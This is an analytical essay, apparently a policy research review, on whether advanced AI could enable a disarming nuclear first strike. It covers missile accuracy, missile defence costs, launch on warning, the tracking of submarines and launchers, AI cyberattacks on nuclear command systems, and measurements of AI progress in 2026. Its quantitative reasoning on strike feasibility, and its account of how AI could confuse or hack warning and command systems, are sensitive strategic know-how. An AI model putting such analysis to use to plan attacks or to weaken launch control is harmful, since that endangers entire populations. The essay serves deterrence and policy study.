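RAND expected early Soviet missiles to have a CEP of about 5 nautical miles, meaning that half would land within that distance of the target, and to damage parked bombers a little over 4 miles from the explosion. With these values, the formula gives one missile about a 40 per cent chance of damaging the bombers, which matches RAND's own figure. With a CEP of 2 miles, the chance rises to more than 95 per cent.

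Hardening works by shrinking *R*. A one-megaton bomb could destroy an unsheltered American missile from about 7 miles away, so an attacking missile with a 5-mile CEP would have a 74 per cent chance of success. If a shelter cut *R* to 1 mile, the chance would fall below 3 per cent. Engineers had assumed that structures could withstand a blast pressure of at most 30 or 40 pounds per square inch, until Paul Weidlinger, working with Wohlstetter's team, designed an underground silo to withstand 200.

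But silos protect only against inaccurate missiles. If the CEP falls to half a mile, the same sheltered missile faces a 94 per cent chance of destruction. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that a similar change has occurred worldwide. States have protected their arsenals mainly by hardening and concealing them. In their account, better accuracy has undercut hardening and advances in remote sensing have undercut concealment, so deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal.

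Accuracy also affects how many people an attack would kill. A weapon's lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of its explosive yield, so halving the CEP helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. A more accurate missile can therefore destroy the same target with a much smaller warhead. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) draws on Lieber and Press to suggest that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken one of the moral restraints on ordering it.

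An attacker with a high chance of destroying each silo may still fail to destroy them all. Suppose the attacker sends two warheads at each of 300 silos, and each warhead has a 94 per cent chance of destroying its target. On average, about one silo survives. If one missile in ten also malfunctions, about seven survive. These figures again assume independent failures, and a guidance fault common to all the attacking missiles could leave many more silos intact.

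Mobile launchers depend on concealment, so an attacker has to find and track them. A launcher that can travel at 50 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within 25 kilometres of its last known position when a missile arrives half an hour later, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. The area is only about 220 square kilometres if the missile arrives in ten minutes. Faster missiles and more frequent observation reinforce each other. A state that relied on its rival seeing its launchers only occasionally could therefore lose much of its protection even if the launchers did not change.

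Critics doubt that seekers will keep the advantage. A 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society objects that Lieber and Press did not compare what hiders and seekers could each do with new technology. Networked sensors may become more vulnerable to electronic warfare, anti-satellite weapons will improve, and states may put their weapons on more varied platforms, perhaps including autonomous ones. The letter also calls Lieber and Press's statements about using conventional weapons against nuclear forces too broad and poorly supported.

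The argument that retaliatory forces are becoming more vulnerable looks stronger for silos than for mobile forces. A silo cannot move, so if an adversary's missiles become more accurate, its owner can do little except harden the silo further, defend it or launch before the incoming missile lands. The crew of a mobile launcher or submarine can respond to a new sensor by changing how they hide, if the sensor is noticed in time. The critics' countermeasures are plausible, but most take years to build.

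### What it costs to cancel a weapon

Whether a state can restore its deterrent after a setback depends partly on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, an attacker adds a missile for $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the defender would spend only a tenth as much. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse the ratio in this way by making the leading state's weapons much cheaper to develop.

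The price of one interceptor can understate the cost of stopping a missile. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, a defender needs four to stop a given missile with about 94 per cent confidence, which raises the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's from ten to forty. Cheap decoys that the defence cannot tell from warheads raise it further. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer who in the 1960s studied ways to limit the damage from a nuclear war, recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that he found the offence dominated the strategic balance.

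A poor ratio matters most between rivals of similar wealth. A state with a hundred times its rival's budget can afford to spend ten dollars for each dollar its rival spends, so a defence that would be hopeless against Russia might be affordable against North Korea. The ratio also leaves out time. A state may be able to replace a vulnerable force cheaply over ten years, but that is too slow if its rival will be ready to strike in two.

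In February 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, set three criteria for missile defences, including any developed under Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. They had to be effective. They also had to be able to survive attack, because a vulnerable defence would give the enemy a reason to strike it first. Finally, they had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding defence had to be cheaper than adding enough offence to overcome it. Otherwise the other side could build more missiles, and both would end up with larger arsenals without being safer.

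A defence could meet all three of Nitze's criteria and still make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two states have 1,000 warheads each, either could destroy nine-tenths of the other's in a first strike, and each can intercept 100 warheads. The state that strikes first can stop all 100 warheads the other has left, while a state that waits may face up to 1,000 and stop only 100. Because the defence works so much better against a weakened retaliation than against a full attack, both states have a strong reason to strike first. Nitze's second criterion covers only attacks on the defence itself, and his third mostly addresses the arms race.

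### Launching before the warheads land

Launch on warning is a cheap way to save missiles whose silos could not survive a hit, since it needs sensors and fast decisions but no new submarines or shelters. But it risks starting a nuclear war by mistake.

Wohlstetter's team had found a safer way to use uncertain warning. In 1954 they suggested evacuating the bomber bases automatically when unidentified aircraft appeared on radar, with a threshold low enough to send the bombers up two or three times a year. False alarms at that rate were acceptable, and even useful as practice, because bombers could come back after takeoff, whereas ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch. The team later recommended that bombers fly to a set point and return unless they received a definite order to attack.

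In November 1979 NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had a false alarm when a training scenario got into its live computers and appeared as a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the raw data from other sensors, found no missiles and called off the alert.

How much leaders should trust such an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose that a real surprise attack would come once in 1,000 years and that a serious false alarm occurs once every five. An alarm is then real about one time in 200. Now suppose a crisis makes leaders think there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack this week. With the same sensors and the same rate of false alarms, an alarm would now seem 93 per cent likely to be real. If the leaders' estimate of the risk is wrong, their judgement of the alarm will be wrong too, and they will have only minutes to discover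 the error.

If serious false alarms occur about once every five years and leaders launch by mistake after one in a hundred of them, the risk of accidental war is 0.2 per cent a year and nearly 10 per cent over fifty years. If an accidental war is as bad as a deliberate one, a policy of launching on warning is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. It might do so for a state that keeps all its missiles in vulnerable silos, but is unlikely to for a state with submarines safely at sea, since its rival already expects retaliation.

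Such a state would also trade one weakness shared by all its silos for another. If an attacker could disable its warning and command systems, or if the attacker's missiles arrived before anyone could decide to launch, all of the state's missiles would still be in their silos when the attack hit.

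## Technical assessments of whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear state

An attacker is unlikely to destroy all of a state's submarines and mobile launchers because they are scattered and hard to find, but some people expect AI to make it possible to locate every one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that superintelligent systems will find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this possible but uncertain. They point out that nuclear weapons use old, fairly simple technology and are not networked, and that submarines are tiny relative to the ocean. They worry more about the systems that carry launch orders, which an AI might be able to hack.

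In a March 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways a state could take away a rival's ability to launch a second strike. It could destroy the whole arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"). It could disable the command and communication systems so that no order to retaliate gets through. Or it could build missile defences so good that retaliation stops being a threat. They think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence in any of these ways.

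An attacker can also combine strikes on launchers, missile defence and cyberattacks, and each can then be much less effective than it would need to be alone. If a state has 100 mobile launchers carrying one missile each, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the attacker can also shoot down nine in ten of the missiles that survive, the chance that no missile gets through rises to 61 per cent. If a cyberattack also stops half the surviving crews from launching, that chance rises to 78 per cent. These figures assume that each failure is independent of the others.

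Submarines undermine this calculation because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. If one submarine escapes and fires them all, a defence that stops 90 per cent lets about 20 through. Even a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead has only a 13 per cent chance of stopping all 200.

How much retaliation a leader would accept is a political question. Winter-Levy says most academics think destroying 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, since the rest would still devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. By that reasoning, AI could change a government's behaviour well before it made a splendid first strike possible.

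### Finding every weapon at once

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help detect them by combining faint traces from thousands of sensors. But an attacker would have to put many of those sensors in waters that its rival patrols, and the rival could jam them or use decoys that sound like submarines. Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years.

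AI looks more useful against mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is already good at picking out a known type of vehicle from a huge collection of data. But Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a launcher may have moved by the time someone passes on its location and a weapon arrives. The attacker also has a limited number of warheads to use on places where a target might be. An online essay, *superintelligence vs the second strike*, suggests that this would especially constrain China, which has only about 600 warheads.

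Fearon's main objection, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is that an attacker could not know its odds of success. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and cannot be rehearsed, whereas the operators of an air traffic system learn from millions of flights. A plan that needs 1,000 independent steps to work succeeds 37 per cent of the time if each step is 99.9 per cent reliable, and 90 per cent of the time if each is 99.99 per cent reliable. To be 95 per cent sure that a step meets the higher figure, the attacker would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Real plans have some slack, and Fearon allows for minor equipment failures, but he can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. It could run simulations, but nobody would know whether they were accurate or badly misleading.

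This objection is weaker for the parts of a strike than for the whole. A state can test a new way of detecting submarines on its own boats, and it can trail a rival's real submarines in peacetime, as the US Navy did with some success during the Cold War. But it cannot practise destroying all of them within minutes while also hitting silos, launchers and command posts.

Fearon also argues that there are things no intelligence can predict. If a general chooses between plans by tossing coins in a private room, an AI cannot know the choice before the order goes out, because it lacks the information. A submarine captain could choose a route in the same way to prevent an AI from predicting it, but sensors might still detect the submarine.

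Decoys counter observation more directly. If a state hid 100 launchers among 900 convincing fakes, an attacker without enough warheads for all 1,000 would have to decide which to ignore. If the attacker's AI mistook 1 per cent of the real launchers for fakes, one launcher would survive on average.

RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data and better computers won't solve the problem. According to *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, one of Geist's two reasons is that data may be faulty or planted by the enemy. An analyst needs a theory from outside the data to decide which reports to discount, and more reports of doubtful quality don't provide one.

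Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Any set of sensor readings fits many possible arrangements of the enemy's forces. Extra readings rule some of these out but also make the calculation harder. Ten reports that may each be true or false can combine in 1,024 ways, and fifty can combine in more than a thousand trillion. A good program would not check every combination, but Geist thinks the computation needed for a complete picture of the battlefield still grows faster than anyone can add computing power, so the answer could come too late for a commander to use.

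Lin identifies two gaps in this argument. The mathematical results apply to the worst case, and a commander may only face easier ones. Approximate answers can also take far less computation than perfect ones, sometimes with a guarantee that they are within, say, a factor of two of the best.

Neither gap helps an attacker as much as it would in conventional war. Correctly locating 98 out of 100 launchers would be more than enough in most battles, but in a disarming strike it leaves two missiles. The defender also has every reason to make the problem as hard as it can. Still, a worst-case result can't show that a strike would fail against a particular country on a particular day. Fearon reports that Geist considers it certain that AGI could not solve the sensor problems of a splendid first strike. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. The safer conclusion is that the attacker has no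 guarantee of success, which is close to what Fearon concludes from the lack of testing.

*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by Geist and his RAND colleague Alvin Moon, discusses general limits set by computational complexity and the laws of physics, as Fearon notes. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* builds on RAND research into such limits and also considers information theory and the manipulation of the physical world. In a first strike, no amount of reasoning could recover a submarine's sound if it never reached a sensor, and even a missile designed by a superintelligence would take time to arrive. But these general limits do not determine whether a particular submarine can be detected.

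AI may also help a nuclear state hide its forces. Geist expects AI to make military deception more effective, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

In an imagined exchange, Fearon says that if AGI could break into a rival's nuclear command system, the rival should "air-gap" the system, meaning physically separate it from outside networks. If AGI could get around the gap by brainwashing or extorting the people inside, he is "not sure what could be done", and adds that nuclear weapons might not then be among the five most serious problems. Air gaps can't protect the nuclear communications that have to travel by radio, but he expects strong encryption combined with random codes printed on paper to protect them.

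Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to damage a nuclear command system, and also the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which would be hard to destroy even if an attacker knew where they were. A cyberattacker would probably need lasting access to the networks, which risks discovery, and could test its malware only on a model built from incomplete knowledge. Pimpale, who is much more worried about AI than they are, also doubts that anyone could simply hack a warning system. But he thinks the software flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model show how AI could confuse or delay one.

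Delaying a launch could give an attacker time to destroy missiles in their silos, but a submarine at sea can fire later. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that would pass on launch authority if it detected an attack and the leadership did not respond, although Horowitz notes disagreement about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Fearon therefore treats the effects of a cyberattack as temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

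### The cost of stopping what survives

Pimpale argues that AI could make a disarming strike feasible more by lowering costs than by producing new science. He lists six things an attacker must do together: prevent a launch on warning, find and destroy the submarines, find and destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that none of these is physically impossible, but that doing them on the necessary scale has always cost too much. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. He expects the biggest gains in tracking submarines, in missile defence, and in making warheads so accurate that they can be small, which would weaken the taboo.

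His evidence includes the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on overheads such as finance and legal work. Most of this is mental work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for building and launching, which combines engineering with physical labour, materials and bought-in parts. If AI did all the research and overhead work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold cut would also require building and launching to become roughly 70 to 80 per cent cheaper.

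Pimpale thinks this is possible because making the parts takes so much mental work. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over a few units. A large order would spread those costs over more units even without AI, so any rich state could get part of this saving.

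In his interceptor example, the cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, but his forecast supports only a tenfold cut. That would leave an interceptor costing $1 million, the same as the missile, and a defence normally needs several interceptors for each missile.

A first strike could offset the defender's remaining cost disadvantage. If it destroys 95 per cent of the rival's missiles, the rival has to buy 20 missiles, for $20 million, for one more to survive. Intercepting that missile with four interceptors at $1 million each would cost the leading state $4 million, plus whatever it spends on destroying the other 19. So a tenfold cut in interceptor costs could turn the cost-exchange ratio against the weaker side, provided that the first strike can already destroy nearly all of its missiles.

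Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* treats missile defence as what makes a disarming strike viable, because even a well-executed strike will probably miss some weapons. The United States has only 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If it fired four at each of eleven incoming missiles, at least one missile would get through more than a third of the time. In Pimpale's scenario, the attacker would have thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

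Interceptors in orbit bring back the cost problem, because at any moment most of them are out of reach of a given launch area. If one in a hundred is within reach, adding four there means putting another 400 into orbit. That costs $400 million at $1 million each, and $40 million even at $100,000 each. The weaker side's $20 million would again be the smaller expense, at least for missiles launched together from one area. The one-in-a-hundred figure is illustrative, but the comparison depends heavily on it.

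Winter-Levy is also sceptical about the cost of missile defence. He says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but rivals control the data it would have to learn from and could stage misleading missile tests.

Even a perfect missile defense would not protect against every nuclear weapon. Fearon thinks a threatened state could place weapons in advance on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the rival's own territory. He says of an AGI that could also detect and prevent all of this, "That would really be something." His argument that retaliation would remain possible is persuasive, but it is less reassuring about safety. Weapons hidden abroad would be harder to control, and their discovery could start the war they were meant to deter.

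### Can the weaker side respond in time?

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build a disarming capability. States usually renew their nuclear arsenals too slowly to respond in that time. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, that even modest warhead changes typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late this century.

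Defence planners have assumed that science will move at a predictable pace over such periods. Generous and colleagues cite protein structure prediction as a case where this assumption would have been badly wrong. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved. Generous and colleagues also doubt that modifying existing systems could reliably protect them against weaknesses found by AI. They favour preparing many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, though they acknowledge that this could invite a destabilizing arms race.

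The AI methods they describe work best on problems where proposed solutions can be checked quickly and cheaply. A program can produce and test a thousand new algorithms for a code-breaking problem in minutes, for a few hundred dollars. Their list of suitable problems includes finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles, but a complete disarming strike would not qualify. A state with a lead in AI could therefore develop surprising sensors much sooner than a dependable war plan.

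Some countermeasures also take much less time than building a new submarine. A state can cover roads with netting, build decoys or move its launchers more often, none of which requires advanced AI. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible, since China and Russia then keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons and most of their submarines in port. An alarmed government could make such an attack harder fairly quickly by sending out more launchers and submarines. Pimpale grants that tunnels and decoys are also relatively quick to build, but expects the leading state to counter each measure faster than its rival can invent new ones.

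Lin sees an advantage for the defender that Pimpale's argument largely leaves out. A state knows its own forces best and can test how well it hides them, while the attacker has to plan without knowing how the state has hidden them. This advantage shrinks if the AI gap is large, because a lagging state would test its decoys against its own, weaker AI and might settle for ones that the leading state could easily recognize.

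Much also depends on whether the weaker state notices the danger. It would almost certainly notice 100,000 interceptors or sensors spread across an ocean, even if the leading state disguised some of them. But if the leading state suddenly became much better at analysing images and signals it already collects, there might be no visible sign. Winter-Levy thinks this could open windows of vulnerability, especially if AI went from below human level to far above it within months. Political and institutional delays would also slow the leading state, since it would have to test the system and change its plans before relying on it.

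A secret breakthrough in analysis would help an attacker find weapons but would not stop the ones that survived. Pimpale's scheme relies on missile defence to stop those, and missile defence is the hardest part to hide and the slowest to build. A state with a large, varied arsenal and submarines at sea would therefore probably have some warning. A state is in more danger if its arsenal is small, or depends on a few launchers or on submarines that must pass through known narrow waters, because the attacker would have fewer surviving weapons to stop and may not need large-scale missile defence.

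### When leaders believe in a disarming strike

A government may act on a capability that does not exist, or ignore one that does. Horowitz describes three periods in how users' beliefs about a new technology compare with its performance, although he writes about particular military uses of AI and not about AGI. At first, users often think the technology works better than it does, and may trust its advice over their own judgement, an error called automation bias. After disappointments, they enter a "trust gap", in which the technology is better than they believe. With experience, their beliefs come to match its performance, which he calls calibration. He describes the model as notional, and some technologies skip the early hype.

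Automation bias is the most dangerous of these for a leader who hears that an AI has found every enemy weapon. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a computer aid. People with the aid, which was very reliable but not perfect, did worse than people without it. They missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept a claim of 100 per cent certainty without question.

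A trust gap could delay a disarming strike that would work, but the rival may be just as slow to believe in the new capability and so may fail to protect its forces. Horowitz's example of a trust gap is Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were available.

States may never learn how far to trust a technology for a disarming strike, because users learn this through experience and no state has experience of destroying another's nuclear arsenal. Armed forces could learn to judge accurately how well they can track submarines and still be badly wrong about whether they could sink them all at once.

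Fearon thinks a leader would be unlikely to plan a first strike just because the odds of success had improved. He sees more danger in a severe crisis, when each side fears the other is about to attack. A false belief on the weaker side could be enough to worsen such a crisis. Pimpale expects states that doubt their deterrents to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, possibly long before any disarming capability is ready. Goldstein and Salib add that these states might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Either would make retaliation more certain and accidental war more likely.

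Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second strike to take fewer risks of this kind with AI. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may feel more vulnerable, could find automation more tempting. An AI warning system would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a malfunction. Horowitz worries that an officer who trusted an AI system too much would be less likely to question it.

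## Measurements of how fast AI capability arrives and becomes military power

Pimpale's estimate of two to five years to build a disarming capability is reassuring only if the rival notices early. Three delays separate a discovery from a military advantage. The research lag is the time from a new idea to a working AI model, the design lag from the model to a weapon design, and the fielding lag from the design to a force commanders can use. Nearly all the measurements concern the research lag. They don't time it directly, but they show how fast models are improving, and so how soon the next level of ability might arrive.

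### How quickly models improve

Companies train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing tasks well, such as solving science problems or writing code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's pretraining record since GPT-3.5. Pachocki measures it in log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it, then averages the results. A lower number means better prediction.

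GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a 37 per cent chance. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40 per cent), and a model that scored about 0.76 (47 per cent) began to produce major new results in mathematics. These steps look small, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

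Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record of pretraining loss for METR, which evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

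That comparison depends on an unusually slow baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI may have been catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text, all of it OpenAI's own code.

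Pretraining loss also does not measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he released his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. A change in loss can also overstate a change in capability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet*, from the Swedish site Techkoll (2026), reports that METR researchers were trying to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while two broader capability indices did not. They tentatively suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. An intelligence service that tracked only pretraining loss would therefore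 have missed the jump to o3, and might now be overreacting to the 2026 break in trend.

METR also studied Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spending eleven weeks with its internal data and staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with their yearly gain on a combined score from many tests rising from about 15 points to about 29. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps four-fifths of the speed-up.

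Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, suggests that Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may instead be a one-time gain that OpenAI had made a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup.

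Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A foreign government would have needed spies to get that evidence, and METR's researchers were still very uncertain after Anthropic let them see it.

The estimate led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to revise its forecasts. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They roughly define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to beat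 top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

They start from METR's figures, which they interpret as showing that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. Their various methods now give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They expected fast progress and studied it full time, yet the acceleration still surprised them. A defence ministry that waited for a settled forecast would probably get one too late to use. But the forecast covers only office work and AI research, not the time needed to turn either into weapons.

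### What satellites can see

A rival can observe buildings more easily than training methods. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on four buildings and calculated that the units could support about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghosting around the fans in the images suggested that buildings were running. From Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

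Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, with a range of 3 to 12 per cent. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. The gap in total production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

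The best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones despite the fourteenfold difference between the largest sites. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at three to six months, widening to nine as the United States cuts off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the use of American models' outputs for training. Cottier and Bye's comparison covers single sites, and a developer can combine several. The images also don't show whether the chips are serving chatbots or searching sonar recordings, because the cooling towers look the same in both cases.

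### From a model to a weapon

There is much less public evidence on the design lag, and most of it concerns civilian science. Generous and colleagues cite FourCastNet, an AI weather model about 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulation. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, better hardware alone would not have produced such a gain until 2045. They chose weather because modern weapons rely on similar physics simulations. AI has also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of discovery. But laboratories still have to make and test such materials, and faster simulation speeds up only the simulation part of design.

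The gains also seem to depend on how much feedback a model can get. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on several measures of capability, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This is possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. Much weapons work is closer to WeirdML than to a mathematics problem, since a missile test may cost millions and a failed one provides limited information.

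In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. This did not reassure them much, because a country that made one would hide it. They also thought the American national laboratories were doing too little AI research of their own to avoid a surprise.

The fielding lag depends on what has to be built. In the United States, new submarines and modest warhead changes each take about a decade. But a better program for analysing stored satellite images requires no manufacturing, so its owner could start using it as soon as anyone trusted the results. Two events in 2026 suggest roughly how much warning defenders get when the new capability is software.

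### Two surprises in software

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. A jump of this size could come from an unusually large training run. If so, it would bring later progress forward without making the next jump equally large.

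Although the capability arrived seven months ahead of trend, the selected organisations had about two months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, a competitor had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of the same kind of ability, so Anthropic could no longer have had a lead on that test at least.

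Repairs took longer. A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, reported by *Infosecurity Magazine* in November, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the people responsible for the software. So about 4 per cent had a recorded fix some seven months after Glasswing began. A nuclear command system has fewer users and tighter control than ordinary software, so its owner might fix flaws faster, but might also be more reluctant to change anything in a hurry.

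The other surprise came in cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause the research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their statement announced no pause, but a few days later Anthropic changed its rules to ban the use of Claude for developing new ways to break widely used cryptography, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports.

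Public accounts don't make clear when the companies made the discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long American officials had to prepare. Any government that Washington had not told learned from the press that a problem existed, but not which of its own systems to repair. Even a prompt repair would not protect messages that someone had already recorded. AI Forecast Ledger also lists an Axios report that the two companies and Google had told the agency they could potentially break encryption with enough computing power. If the report is right, the discovery favours whoever owns the largest data centres.

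No public account connects the findings with nuclear forces, but they bear on Fearon's expectation that strong encryption, combined with random codes printed on paper, would protect launch orders sent by radio. The paper codes look more reliable than the encryption. A year before the announcement, Generous and colleagues had named code-breaking as a problem well suited to AI.

In both cases a company found the capability, limited access to it and warned at least some of the people at risk. A state that wanted to use such a discovery against a rival would do none of this, so the rival might get no warning. But secrecy may not last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December 2026 that nobody can assume discoveries like these will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

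### Will the change be gradual or sudden?

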